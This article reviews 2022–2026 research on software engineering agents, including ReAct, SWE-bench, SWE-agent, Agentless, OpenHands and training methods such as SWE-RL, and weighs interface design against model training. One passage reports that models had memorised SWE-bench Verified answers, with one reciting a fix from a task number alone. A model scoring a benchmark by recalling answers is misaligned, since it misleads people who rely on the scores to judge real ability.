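# Interface design versus training in software engineering agents: SWE-agent, Agentless and OpenHands

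## Prompted agents before 2024: ReAct and SWE-bench

A software engineering agent is a program in which a large language model reads code files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a task, typically fixing a reported bug. Research on such agents grew quickly in 2024, and three projects did much to shape it: SWE-agent from Princeton University, Agentless from the University of Illinois, and OpenHands from an open-source community. Their developers disagreed about how much an agent's success depends on the training of its language model and how much on the ordinary software around the model.

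In 2024 the software surrounding a model seemed to matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4's success rate on one set of 300 bug reports ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the program that connected it to the code. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in a bare terminal, while the gap for the later GPT-5.4 was only 4 points. Training may well have taken over work that the software used to do, but this comparison cannot establish that, because OpenAI makes both the models and Codex. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes such products as a model and a surrounding program that their makers design and optimize together, so part of Codex's advantage may come from training.

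### The parts of a coding agent

A real bug in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, helps distinguish the terms. A user reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checks each username against a text pattern, and the pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the position just before a final line break. Replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, fixes the bug.

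The model only takes in and produces text. It might well guess the fix from the bug report, but it cannot open Django's files or remember anything from one call to the next. A program called the scaffold makes up for these limits. It sends the model the report and a list of available commands, runs whatever command the model writes, and adds the output to the next prompt. Many engineers call this program a harness. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that usage varies. "Scaffold" can refer to both.

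*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as a language model that repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. On the Django bug, an agent could decide to search for the word "username", read the results, and only then choose a file to open. In a pipeline, the programmer fixes the steps in advance (find the likely files, ask for a fix, test the result), and the model only fills in the content of each one.

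Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model on chosen examples to make it more likely to produce similar text. The examples might be human fixes for thousands of other bugs, or trajectories, which record every command and result in an attempt. Reinforcement learning needs no examples to imitate. The model attempts the Django bug many times, a program scores each attempt, for instance by running tests, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers can change the scaffold without changing the weights, or the weights without changing the scaffold, so they can investigate the dispute by experiment.

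### The ReAct loop

Most of the agents in this dispute descend from ReAct, a prompting method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed at Princeton and Google. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Researchers already knew that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out its reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. But a model that only reasons has no way to check its facts. Others had used models to choose actions in games or on web pages, mostly without written reasoning. ReAct alternates the two. The model writes a thought, then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and appends the result, called an observation. The model then reads everything so far and writes its next thought. An invented trace for the Django bug might run as follows:

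| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report is about usernames, so I should find the code that checks them. | Search for `UsernameValidator` | Two classes in `validators.py` |
| 2 | I need to see the patterns. | Open `validators.py` | Both patterns end in `$` |
| 3 | `$` also matches before a final line break. `\Z` does not. | Replace `$` with `\Z` in both | File saved |
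| 4 | I should try a name that ends in a line break. | Run the check on such a name | Error: invalid username |
| 5 | The check now rejects it. | Submit | |

At step *t*, an agent has a context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), containing all observations and actions so far. It picks its next action according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. An ordinary agent picks from a set *A* of actions, such as search or edit. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything that can be put into language. A thought is an action from *L*. It only adds text to the context, without changing the outside world or returning an observation, so any benefit must come from how that text affects what the model writes next.

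In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without further training. They put a handful of hand-written trajectories in the prompt as examples.

### What the loop added

For the comparisons, Yao and colleagues removed the actions and observations from the ReAct examples to make a reasoning-only prompt, and removed the thoughts to make an acting-only prompt. Two of the four tests concerned facts. HotpotQA has questions that require several Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims to confirm or refute. In both, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. The other two tests required long series of actions: household chores in a text game called ALFWorld, and shopping in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products where the agent must buy one that fits a description. They did not run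 a reasoning-only prompt on these two tests because reasoning alone cannot move an object or buy anything.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

*Percentage correct or successful, with PaLM-540B. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts.*

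On factual questions, ReAct beat acting alone by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER, but it scored lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under reasoning-only prompts and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which included endlessly repeating the same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% under reasoning-only prompts. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best scores came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over many reasoning-only answers, switching from one method to the other when the first got stuck or its answer was uncertain. These combinations reached 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER, far below the 67.5% and 89.5% achieved by specialised trained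 systems.

ReAct became known for its results on long tasks, which are more like fixing a bug than answering quiz questions is. On ALFWorld, the best of its six prompts scored 71%, 26 points more than acting alone, though the average over the six was 57%. On WebShop, it gained 10 points over acting alone. ReAct also beat systems trained for these benchmarks. An ALFWorld agent trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories per type of task scored 37%, and the best trained WebShop agent scored 29.1%.

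*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, rather than to the alternation of thought and action. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupt the results. ReAct's original design partly supports this explanation, since every ALFWorld prompt contained examples of the same type of chore as the one being tested. But the acting-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed, so similarity between chores can hardly explain all of the 26-point gap between them and ReAct. Perhaps the thoughts helped mainly as extra task-specific text to copy. If so, the ALFWorld result is weak evidence about software, where a new bug seldom resembles a worked example so closely.

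Yao and colleagues also report in the appendix that, with the same ALFWorld prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3 succeeded in 78.4% of games and PaLM in 70.9%. They suggested that GPT-3 might have done better because it had been fine-tuned to follow human instructions.

### Training the loop in 2022

In a experiment more directly relevant to the dispute, also from the same paper, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 HotpotQA trajectories in which ReAct had reached the correct answer. They repeated this with trajectories from the other three kinds of prompt.

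Before this training, ReAct was the worst of the four methods at both model sizes, because the small models could not learn to combine reasoning and acting from a few examples. After it, ReAct was the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on bare answers or bare reasoning teaches a model to memorize facts, possibly false ones, whereas fine-tuning on trajectories teaches it how to find information, which carries over to new questions.

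ReAct, the paper that made prompted agents popular, already had evidence that training on a few thousand examples could outweigh a large difference in model size. Its conclusion named reinforcement learning as a promising next step, and Shunyu Yao, the first author, returned to that subject in 2025. However, the evidence on training came from trivia questions, and nobody yet had a good way to measure the same effect on real software.

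### SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for measuring software engineering agents. Yao and Karthik Narasimhan co-wrote both this paper and ReAct. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

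For each task, a system receives the issue text and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The evaluation program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else has broken. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The system never sees these tests. In the Django case, any patch that rejected names with a trailing line break and left the rest of Django working would pass, whether or not it used `\Z`. Most tasks are harder than this. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touches 33 of them.

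Because full SWE-bench runs were expensive, the group released Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, in March 2024. Lite is also easier by design, since its selection rules exclude fixes that span more than one file, very short issue descriptions, and issues that depend on images or links.

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, has 500 tasks and addresses a different defect. Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. One issue was about a scikit-learn function that ignored one of its settings, but passing the hidden test required a warning with an exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw. GPT-4o in its best scaffold resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified, so scores from different sets are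 not directly comparable.

Verified became the standard benchmark but eventually stopped being reliable. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), auditors re-examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Models had also seen the answers in training. Given only the task number of the Django username bug, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the issue and the fix. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page put the top score at 97% in September 2026. That is only 15 failures, far fewer than the number of flawed tasks, and it is hard to see how a model could do this without remembering some of the original fixes.

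### The starting point in early 2024

Jimenez and colleagues produced the first SWE-bench results by testing models without any interaction. In this minimal pipeline, a search formula called BM25 ranked the codebase's files by the words they shared with the issue, the scaffold pasted as many of the top files into the prompt as would fit, and the model wrote a patch in a single response. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% (about 30) and Claude 3 Opus, the best model tested, resolved 3.79% (about 87). On SWE-bench Lite, they resolved 2.67% and 4.33%, respectively.

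Much of the failure came from outside the models. When limited to 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2's resolution rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22% as the limit rose from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, apparently because irrelevant code distracted it. The models also could not run anything, and only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches were well-formed enough to apply. But better search alone would not have solved most tasks. Claude 3 Opus resolved only 9.39% even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, cut down to the code around the lines that the human fix had changed.

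SWE-bench also tested training by fine-tuning CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on human fixes from 37 other projects. The resulting model, SWE-Llama, worked only when it was given exactly the files that the human fix had edited. In that setting, the 13-billion-parameter version resolved 3.97% of tasks, not far behind Claude 2's 4.8%. Given the files that BM25 found, it resolved only 0.70%. Its training prompts had contained only files that needed changes, so it had learned to edit every file it saw, and it kept doing so when most of them were irrelevant.

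Jimenez and colleagues described their SWE-bench baselines as the simplest available and invited others to try agents. Within months, Yang and colleagues, a group that included some of the same people, built SWE-agent, which ran a ReAct loop on the benchmark without changing the model's weights.

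## 2024: SWE-agent's interface against Agentless's fixed pipeline

Human programmers usually work in editors that flag syntax errors, jump to definitions and keep the file in view during changes, rather than in a bare command line. The models of early 2024 could not read a graphical screen well enough to use such editors. Irrelevant text, which people can skim past, also easily degraded the models' performance. Yang and colleagues therefore treated models as a new kind of user that needs its own software, which they called the agent-computer interface (ACI). An ACI consists of the commands a model can issue and the format of the results it receives.

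The SWE-agent paper held the model fixed and argued that a better interface raises the share of tasks the model resolves. None of its experiments compared interface changes with training, so they don't show whether interfaces matter more.

### The parts of the interface

SWE-agent runs a ReAct loop in a Linux shell and adds a small set of commands. Three of these are search commands, which find file names, text in one file, and text across a folder. In a plain shell, searching for a common word can fill the model's context with useless lines. If a search has more than 50 results, SWE-agent returns none of them and prompts the model to narrow the search.

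To read code, the model opens a file in a viewer that displays up to 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. It can scroll or jump to a line. To edit, the model gives the numbers of the first and last lines to replace and the new text, and the viewer then displays the changed code. The usual shell tools either rewrite the whole file or substitute text through terse, error-prone instructions, and they print nothing afterward, so the model needs another turn to check the result.

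Before SWE-agent keeps an edit to a Python file, it runs a checker that detects syntax errors and undefined names. If the edit has introduced one, SWE-agent discards the edit and shows the model the error, the edited code, and the original code. Yang and colleagues found all three useful. Without the edited code, for example, models more often repeated the same faulty command. The check can also make legitimate edits harder. To remove an argument from a long function, a model must first delete every use of it further down, since changing the top line alone would leave undefined names.

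Finally, SWE-agent shortens the interaction history by keeping the last five observations in full and reducing each older one to a single line. This removes outdated copies of files from the context while keeping the model's earlier thoughts and actions. The prompt also includes the full trajectory of a previously solved task as a demonstration.

### How much the interface added

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench (286 of 2,294 tasks), compared with 3.79% for the best earlier system. Most of that gain could have come simply from letting the model interact with the code, so Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with a plain Linux shell. On SWE-bench Lite, the model resolved 11.0% of tasks with the shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent.

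The SWE-agent paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no demonstration in its prompt and resolved 7.33%. The gain was 7 points when both agents had a demonstration and 9 when neither did. The same model had resolved 2.67% of Lite in the simple search-and-answer pipeline, so with a demonstration, the plain shell loop added about 8 points and the interface about 7 more.

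They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 | – |
| No edit command | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| No syntax check | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| Old observations kept in full | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 | 2.3 |
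| No demonstration | 16.3 | 1.7 |

*Percentage of the 300 Lite tasks resolved, with GPT-4 Turbo.*

With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3. The loss from removing the edit command and the gap between SWE-agent and the plain shell are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. One-by-one search scored about two standard errors below the complete version, and the whole-file view slightly less than two. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Testing every version on the same 300 tasks makes the comparisons somewhat more reliable, but individual results were unstable. Yang and colleagues ran the complete version six times, and although the totals ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%, their figures imply that any two runs disagreed on about 12% of the tasks.

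The one-by-one search, which imitates "find next" in ordinary editors, is the best evidence that models need different tools from people. When a search returned many matches, agents tended to go through every one, which used up their budget or their context. Agents with this search scored lower than agents with no search commands, though the gap is within the noise.

The syntax check seems to have helped because the model often made faulty edits. In 51.7% of the full SWE-bench runs, the check rejected at least one edit. The model's attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one rejection that rate fell to 57.2%. The check restores the file to a working state and alerts the model to the mistake at once. Otherwise, a misplaced bracket would stay in the file, the next test run would fail for a reason unrelated to the bug, and the model might build further edits on the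 broken one. Some of the drop to 57.2% must occur because harder edits fail more often. Still, the model failed to fix its own syntax in about four out of ten cases despite seeing the error message, a problem that the interface can reduce but not eliminate.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 248 failed attempts on Lite by cause, after checking that its labels matched their own on 87% of a sample of 15. In 23.4% of the failures, the agent got stuck in a series of bad edits, which a better editor might prevent. In 52.0%, it changed a reasonable part of the code but wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and a new search or editing command would do little to help.

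### Agentless and its objections to agents

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether the model should choose its own steps at all, and raised three objections to agents. First, tools need carefully designed inputs and outputs, and in a loop, a badly designed or misused tool spoils later turns as well as the current one. Second, agents choose each next step with little checking, sometimes for 30 or 40 turns, so they wander, and people reading the trajectory struggle to find what went wrong. Third, models are poor at recognising misleading information, so one mistake can distort everything after it.

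Both groups thought that clumsy tools harm a model, but they differed over whether to redesign the tools or remove them. SWE-agent's trajectories also fit the complaint about wandering. Its successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while the unsuccessful ones averaged 21, and the extra steps seldom saved an attempt that had started badly. But Xia and colleagues based their case on "the limited abilities of current LLMs". If a later model could detect its own mistakes, the objections about wandering and misleading information would be much weaker, even with the same scaffold.

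Agentless has three phases, and the programmer fixes their order. It begins by narrowing down where the fix belongs:

1. The model sees the issue and a tree of all the file and folder names, and lists suspicious files. A separate search compares the issue's text with chunks of code by meaning. Agentless combines the two lists and keeps three files.
2. The model sees a skeleton of those files, mainly the headings of classes and functions, and picks the ones that look relevant.
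3. The model sees the full code of its picks and names the places to edit. Agentless repeats this step to get four separate sets of places.

On the Django username bug, the tree would show `validators.py` among the user account code, the skeleton would show two classes that check usernames, and the last step would lead to the two text patterns.

In the repair phase, Agentless shows the model each set of edit locations with ten lines of code on either side and asks for ten patches per set, 40 in all. Each patch contains the old code and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole file.

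Agentless then chooses one of the 40 patches. It first runs the project's existing tests, except those the model identifies as ones a correct fix might change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. These regression tests check that old behaviour still works, but they cannot check that the bug is gone because no test for it exists yet. So the model also writes 40 candidate reproduction tests, which should fail while the bug is present and pass after the fix. Agentless discards any that do not show the bug in the original code, takes the most common of the rest, and keeps the patches that pass it. If no patch passes, it ignores that test. It then selects the patch that appears most often, treating patches that differ only in spacing and comments as identical.

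SWE-agent often wrote reproduction tests too. Of its 286 successful runs on the full benchmark, 156 began by creating, filling in and running a small script. But the agent decided whether to write a test and how to use the result, whereas Agentless applies the result by a fixed rule.

### Was it the simplicity?

With GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, Agentless resolved 32.0% of the tasks (96) at an average cost of $0.70 per task, and SWE-agent resolved 18.3% (55) at $2.53. The 13.7-point gap is about four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. SWE-agent cost more because an agent sends the model its growing record at every turn. It used about 498,000 tokens per task, compared with about 78,000 for Agentless.

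Xia and colleagues took the result as a sign that the field had overlooked simple methods. It is a fair reading of the cost. As an explanation of the resolve rate it is much weaker, because Agentless submitted its pick of 40 patches and SWE-agent submitted the only one it had. Their own tests of the selection phase give some idea of how much this mattered:

| How Agentless chose among its patches | Tasks resolved |
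|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 77 |
| Vote and regression tests | 81 |
| Vote, regression tests and reproduction tests | 96 |
| Perfect choice (hypothetical) | 126 |

Running tests on the candidate patches accounts for 19 of the 41 tasks by which Agentless led SWE-agent. The other 22 may be due to the pipeline, to voting over 40 samples, or to both. Xia and colleagues did not report a score for a single patch, which would have been the natural comparison with SWE-agent. The closest version they reported generated one patch for each of the four sets of edit locations, still used all the tests to choose among them, and resolved 80 tasks.

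The reproduction tests did this well even though most of them were wrong. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but the human developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests. When every patch fails the reproduction test, Agentless falls back on its other checks, which evidently saves many correct patches.

SWE-agent would also have gained from more attempts. In the six runs by Yang and colleagues with GPT-4 Turbo, at least one attempt succeeded on 32.67% of Lite, slightly more than Agentless resolved. SWE-agent would need a way to select the right attempt to turn that into a real score. Agentless selected a correct patch in 96 of the 126 tasks where it had generated one, or about three quarters. If SWE-agent chose equally well among six attempts, it would resolve around 25% of Lite, at a cost of more than $10 per task. This rough estimate suggests that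 sampling and selection explain much of the gap but not all of it, and that the pipeline's main advantage was making repeated attempts cheap.

The results for other agents in Xia and colleagues' comparison also count against a general lesson about simplicity. AutoCodeRover-v2, an open-source agent with commands for finding specific classes and methods, resolved 92 Lite tasks with GPT-4o, only four fewer than Agentless. MentatBot, a commercial agent that, like Agentless, used GPT-4o and generated tests, resolved 114. SWE-agent was one of the weaker agents by then, so Agentless's wide margin over it did not show that Agentless was better than agents in general.

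The pipeline also had a weakness, which is that it cannot go back and search again if it has picked the wrong part of the code. After the first localization step, the chosen files included everything the human fix had touched in 82% of tasks. By the last step, a typical set of locations did so in only about half. Xia and colleagues set aside 51 Lite issues with missing information, misleading suggestions or the exact fix in the text, then sorted the rest by how much they revealed about the location of the bug. Agentless kept up with the leading closed-source agents where the issue named the location or contained a useful keyword, but the closed-source agents did better where it gave no clue. About half of all Lite issues mention the file that needs editing, so the benchmark is rather favourable to a fixed pipeline.

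Both scaffolds, one with an agent and one without, worked better when they showed the model only part of a file. Agentless located the right classes and functions in 58.3% of tasks when given skeletons and 53.7% when given complete files, and using skeletons cost about a seventh as much. SWE-agent lost 5.3 points when its viewer showed whole files.

### The scores of October 2024

Agentless performed best of the open-source scaffolds that OpenAI tried on SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-4o scoring 33.2%. This was useful independent confirmation, though OpenAI ran each scaffold only once. Xia and colleagues later reported 38.8% with the same model, perhaps because they had improved Agentless in the meantime.

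An agent soon passed Agentless. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced an upgraded model that resolved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold was almost the opposite of Agentless because it let the model decide every next step. Anthropic built it on SWE-agent's code but reduced it to a short prompt, a shell and one tool for viewing and editing files. Some tasks took more than 100 turns. According to Anthropic, the upgraded model corrected itself more often than earlier ones and tried different solutions instead of repeating a mistake, abilities that Xia and colleagues had found missing.

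Anthropic's engineers still worked on interface design. They put a lot of effort into the descriptions of the two tools and wanted other developers to do the same. When models mixed up file paths after changing folders, the engineers made the editing tool require full paths. They also tried several ways of specifying an edit. They found that quoting the old text, as in Agentless, worked most reliably, provided the tool rejected any quotation that did not match exactly one place in the file.

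| Scaffold | Model | Resolve rate on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 23.2 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 38.4 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 38.8 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 33.6 |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 33.4 |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 49.0 |

Agentless's 38.8% and Anthropic's 49.0% came from different models as well as different scaffolds, so the 10-point gap doesn't show that simple agents had overtaken pipelines. Replacing SWE-agent with Agentless added 15.6 points when both used GPT-4o. Replacing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the upgraded one in Anthropic's scaffold also added 15.6 points. The upgraded model had the same price and speed as the old one, so better training is a likelier cause than a larger model. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* also lists Claude 3 Opus, the company's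 largest model from earlier in the year, at 22.2%.

Anthropic designed its scaffold around the upgraded model, which might have put the original at a disadvantage. There is little sign of that, since the original scored practically the same in SWE-agent as in Anthropic's scaffold. The table doesn't include a run of Agentless with the upgraded Claude, which would have shown whether a model that could correct itself still gained anything from a pipeline that didn't allow self-correction.

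## 2024 to 2026: OpenHands and the move to training models

OpenHands began in 2024 as OpenDevin, an open-source project inspired by the commercial coding agent Devin. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for agents that can do most of what a developer does at a computer, including browsing the web. OpenHands let the model write programs, whereas SWE-agent gave it a set of specially designed commands.

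### A general agent that acts by writing code

The main OpenHands agent follows the CodeAct approach, in which nearly every action is code, whether shell commands, Python, or instructions for a web browser. One action can therefore do the work of several. On the Django username bug, a few lines of Python could find every pattern ending in `$` and test each one on a name with a trailing line break in a single turn.

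For each task, OpenHands starts a sandbox, an isolated Linux system where the model's mistakes cannot harm the user's computer. A small server inside the sandbox runs the code and returns the output. OpenHands keeps every action, result and user message in a chronological log called the event stream. An agent is a function that reads this log and returns the next action. The user can step in during a task.

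Wang and colleagues adapted some of SWE-agent's editing commands into Python functions that the model can call. They added a function only when the model could not easily write the code itself, or when the job needed another model, such as one that transcribes speech. For example, a model that can already read a data file with a standard Python library does not need a special tool for it.

With GPT-4o, OpenHands resolved 22.0% of SWE-bench Lite, slightly more than SWE-agent but well below Agentless's 32.0%. The gap closed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists 41.7% for OpenHands and 40.7% for Agentless on Lite, and 53.0% and 50.8% on Verified. On Lite, Agentless gained about 9 points with the change of model and OpenHands almost 20. The OpenHands developers were also revising their agent, so the change of model may not explain all of its gain. Still,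 this is what one would expect if a pipeline helps less once the model can correct its own mistakes.

### Neubig's case for a single agent

Many developers at the time were building teams of specialised agents. Graham Neubig argued against this in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, drawing on his experience as one of the creators of OpenHands. His example was CodeR, in which one language model plays five roles, each with its own prompt and tools. A manager writes a plan, and other agents reproduce the bug, locate it, edit the code and verify the result.

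Neubig saw three problems with using several agents. A verifier cannot search for the bug again, because only the locating agent has the search tools. Information gets lost when one agent passes a summary to the next. And several agents mean more code to maintain. He proposed one model, one action space and one prompt. General tools for writing code, running it and browsing cover most of what the specialists do, and developers can combine any remaining tools. He found combining the prompts harder. OpenHands joined all the instructions together, which costs more and may distract the model, and he suggested retrieving only the relevant ones instead. He still favoured several agents where one holds privileged information or where they act for different people.

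Neubig offered no experiment comparing the two designs, and OpenHands itself delegated web browsing to a specialist agent in its 2024 tests. His first objection is still persuasive, and it applies equally to Agentless's fixed steps. His argument also makes the model's own abilities more important. If a general model lacks some ability, he wrote, developers can train it further.

### Imitating successful attempts

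Neubig and other OpenHands developers took up such training themselves. It requires tasks for an agent to attempt and tests to score the attempts. SWE-bench included about 19,000 training tasks but no working environments to run them in. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 tasks with runnable tests from 11 other Python projects, which took about 200 hours of human work.

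"Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym" (2024) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at SWE-Gym tasks in OpenHands. Training on 491 trajectories that passed the tests raised the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The paper also describes training a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a trajectory had succeeded. Using the verifier to choose among several attempts raised the score to 32.0%, a gain almost as large as the one from fine-tuning.

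In March 2025, the OpenHands developers released OpenHands LM 32B, which started from the same Qwen model and resolved 37.2% of Verified. Wang, in *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B*, called SWE-Gym an "RL-based framework", but the announcement describes imitation: an existing agent generates attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model on those that succeeded. The two methods have different objectives. If π(τ) is the probability that the model produces trajectory τ, and *R*(τ) is the reward for it, then:

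- Imitation maximises the sum of log π(τ) over a stored set of successful trajectories.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the average of *R*(τ) over trajectories that the model itself produces.

In imitation learning, the examples usually come from a stronger model and contain no failures. Reinforcement learning also uses low-scoring attempts, by making the actions in them less likely. The "RL-based" label has some basis because the tests act as a reward that decides which examples to keep, but the model never learns from its own failures.

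Pan and colleagues tried something closer to reinforcement learning. They had their fine-tuned model attempt SWE-Gym tasks and then trained it on its successful attempts. This helped in Moatless Tools, a scaffold with a more fixed workflow, but not in OpenHands.

The SWE-agent group, by then split between Stanford and Princeton, also began training models by imitation. Few pull requests come with good tests, which limits how many tasks SWE-bench's method can collect. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues instead set up one working copy of each project and introduced bugs into it. They asked a model to rewrite functions badly, altered code mechanically, undid old pull requests, and combined the resulting bugs. They kept every change that made a passing test fail, and had a model write issue descriptions. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and some 20 hours of one author's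 time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted thousands of these tasks in SWE-agent, and the team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 5,016 of its successful trajectories. The score on Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2% with the scaffold unchanged. This 33-point gain is far larger than the 7 points SWE-agent's interface had added to GPT-4 Turbo on Lite, although a model that can barely use the scaffold at first has more room to improve. The fine-tuned model still scored well below Claude, which resolved 58.2%. Later training sets led to much higher scores. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a rise from 22.0% to 64.0% for an open 30-billion-parameter model.

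### SWE-RL: reinforcement learning in a pipeline

The Illinois researchers moved into training through work with Meta. Lingming Zhang, a co-author of Agentless, also co-wrote *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), which thanks two other Agentless co-authors, Steven Xia and Yinlin Deng, for help setting up Agentless. To avoid depending on a proprietary teacher model, the team trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on public GitHub data.

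Their scaffold, Agentless Mini, simplifies the first phase of Agentless. The model chooses whole files and leaves the exact location to the repair phase. Training covers only the repair phase. The model receives an issue and the full text of several files, reasons in writing, and produces a patch. The input includes some files that need no changes, because an earlier version of the model had learned to edit every file it saw, as SWE-Llama had in 2023.

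Running tests for millions of pull requests would have been impractical, so the reward compares the model's patch with the one that human developers accepted:

*R*(τ) = −1 if the answer has the wrong format

*R*(τ) = similarity(model's patch, human patch) otherwise

A standard Python function computes the similarity, which ranges from 0 for no shared text to 1 for identical patches. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but exact matches were so rare that the model learned little.

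A reward of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard issue and poor on an easy one. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore samples several answers to the same issue and compares them with one another. For a group of *n* rewards, the advantage of answer *i* is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Further terms in GRPO limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point. SWE-RL used groups of 16, but four invented answers to the Django bug are enough to show the calculation:

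| Model's patch | Fixes the bug? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable format | No | −1.0 | −1.60 |
| Adds a separate check for line breaks | Yes | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Replaces `$` in one of the two classes | Only half | 0.6 | +0.53 |
| Replaces `$` in both classes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.07 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.75, so the last answer scores (1.0 − 0.2) / 0.75, or about 1.07. The reward is flawed because training makes the incomplete fix more likely but does not encourage the separate check, which works but looks unlike the human patch. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their reward may discourage correct solutions that take a different form.

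The model trained with SWE-RL resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified with 500 patches per task and 33.6% with 20. GPT-4o had reached 38.8% in the original Agentless with 40 patches per task.

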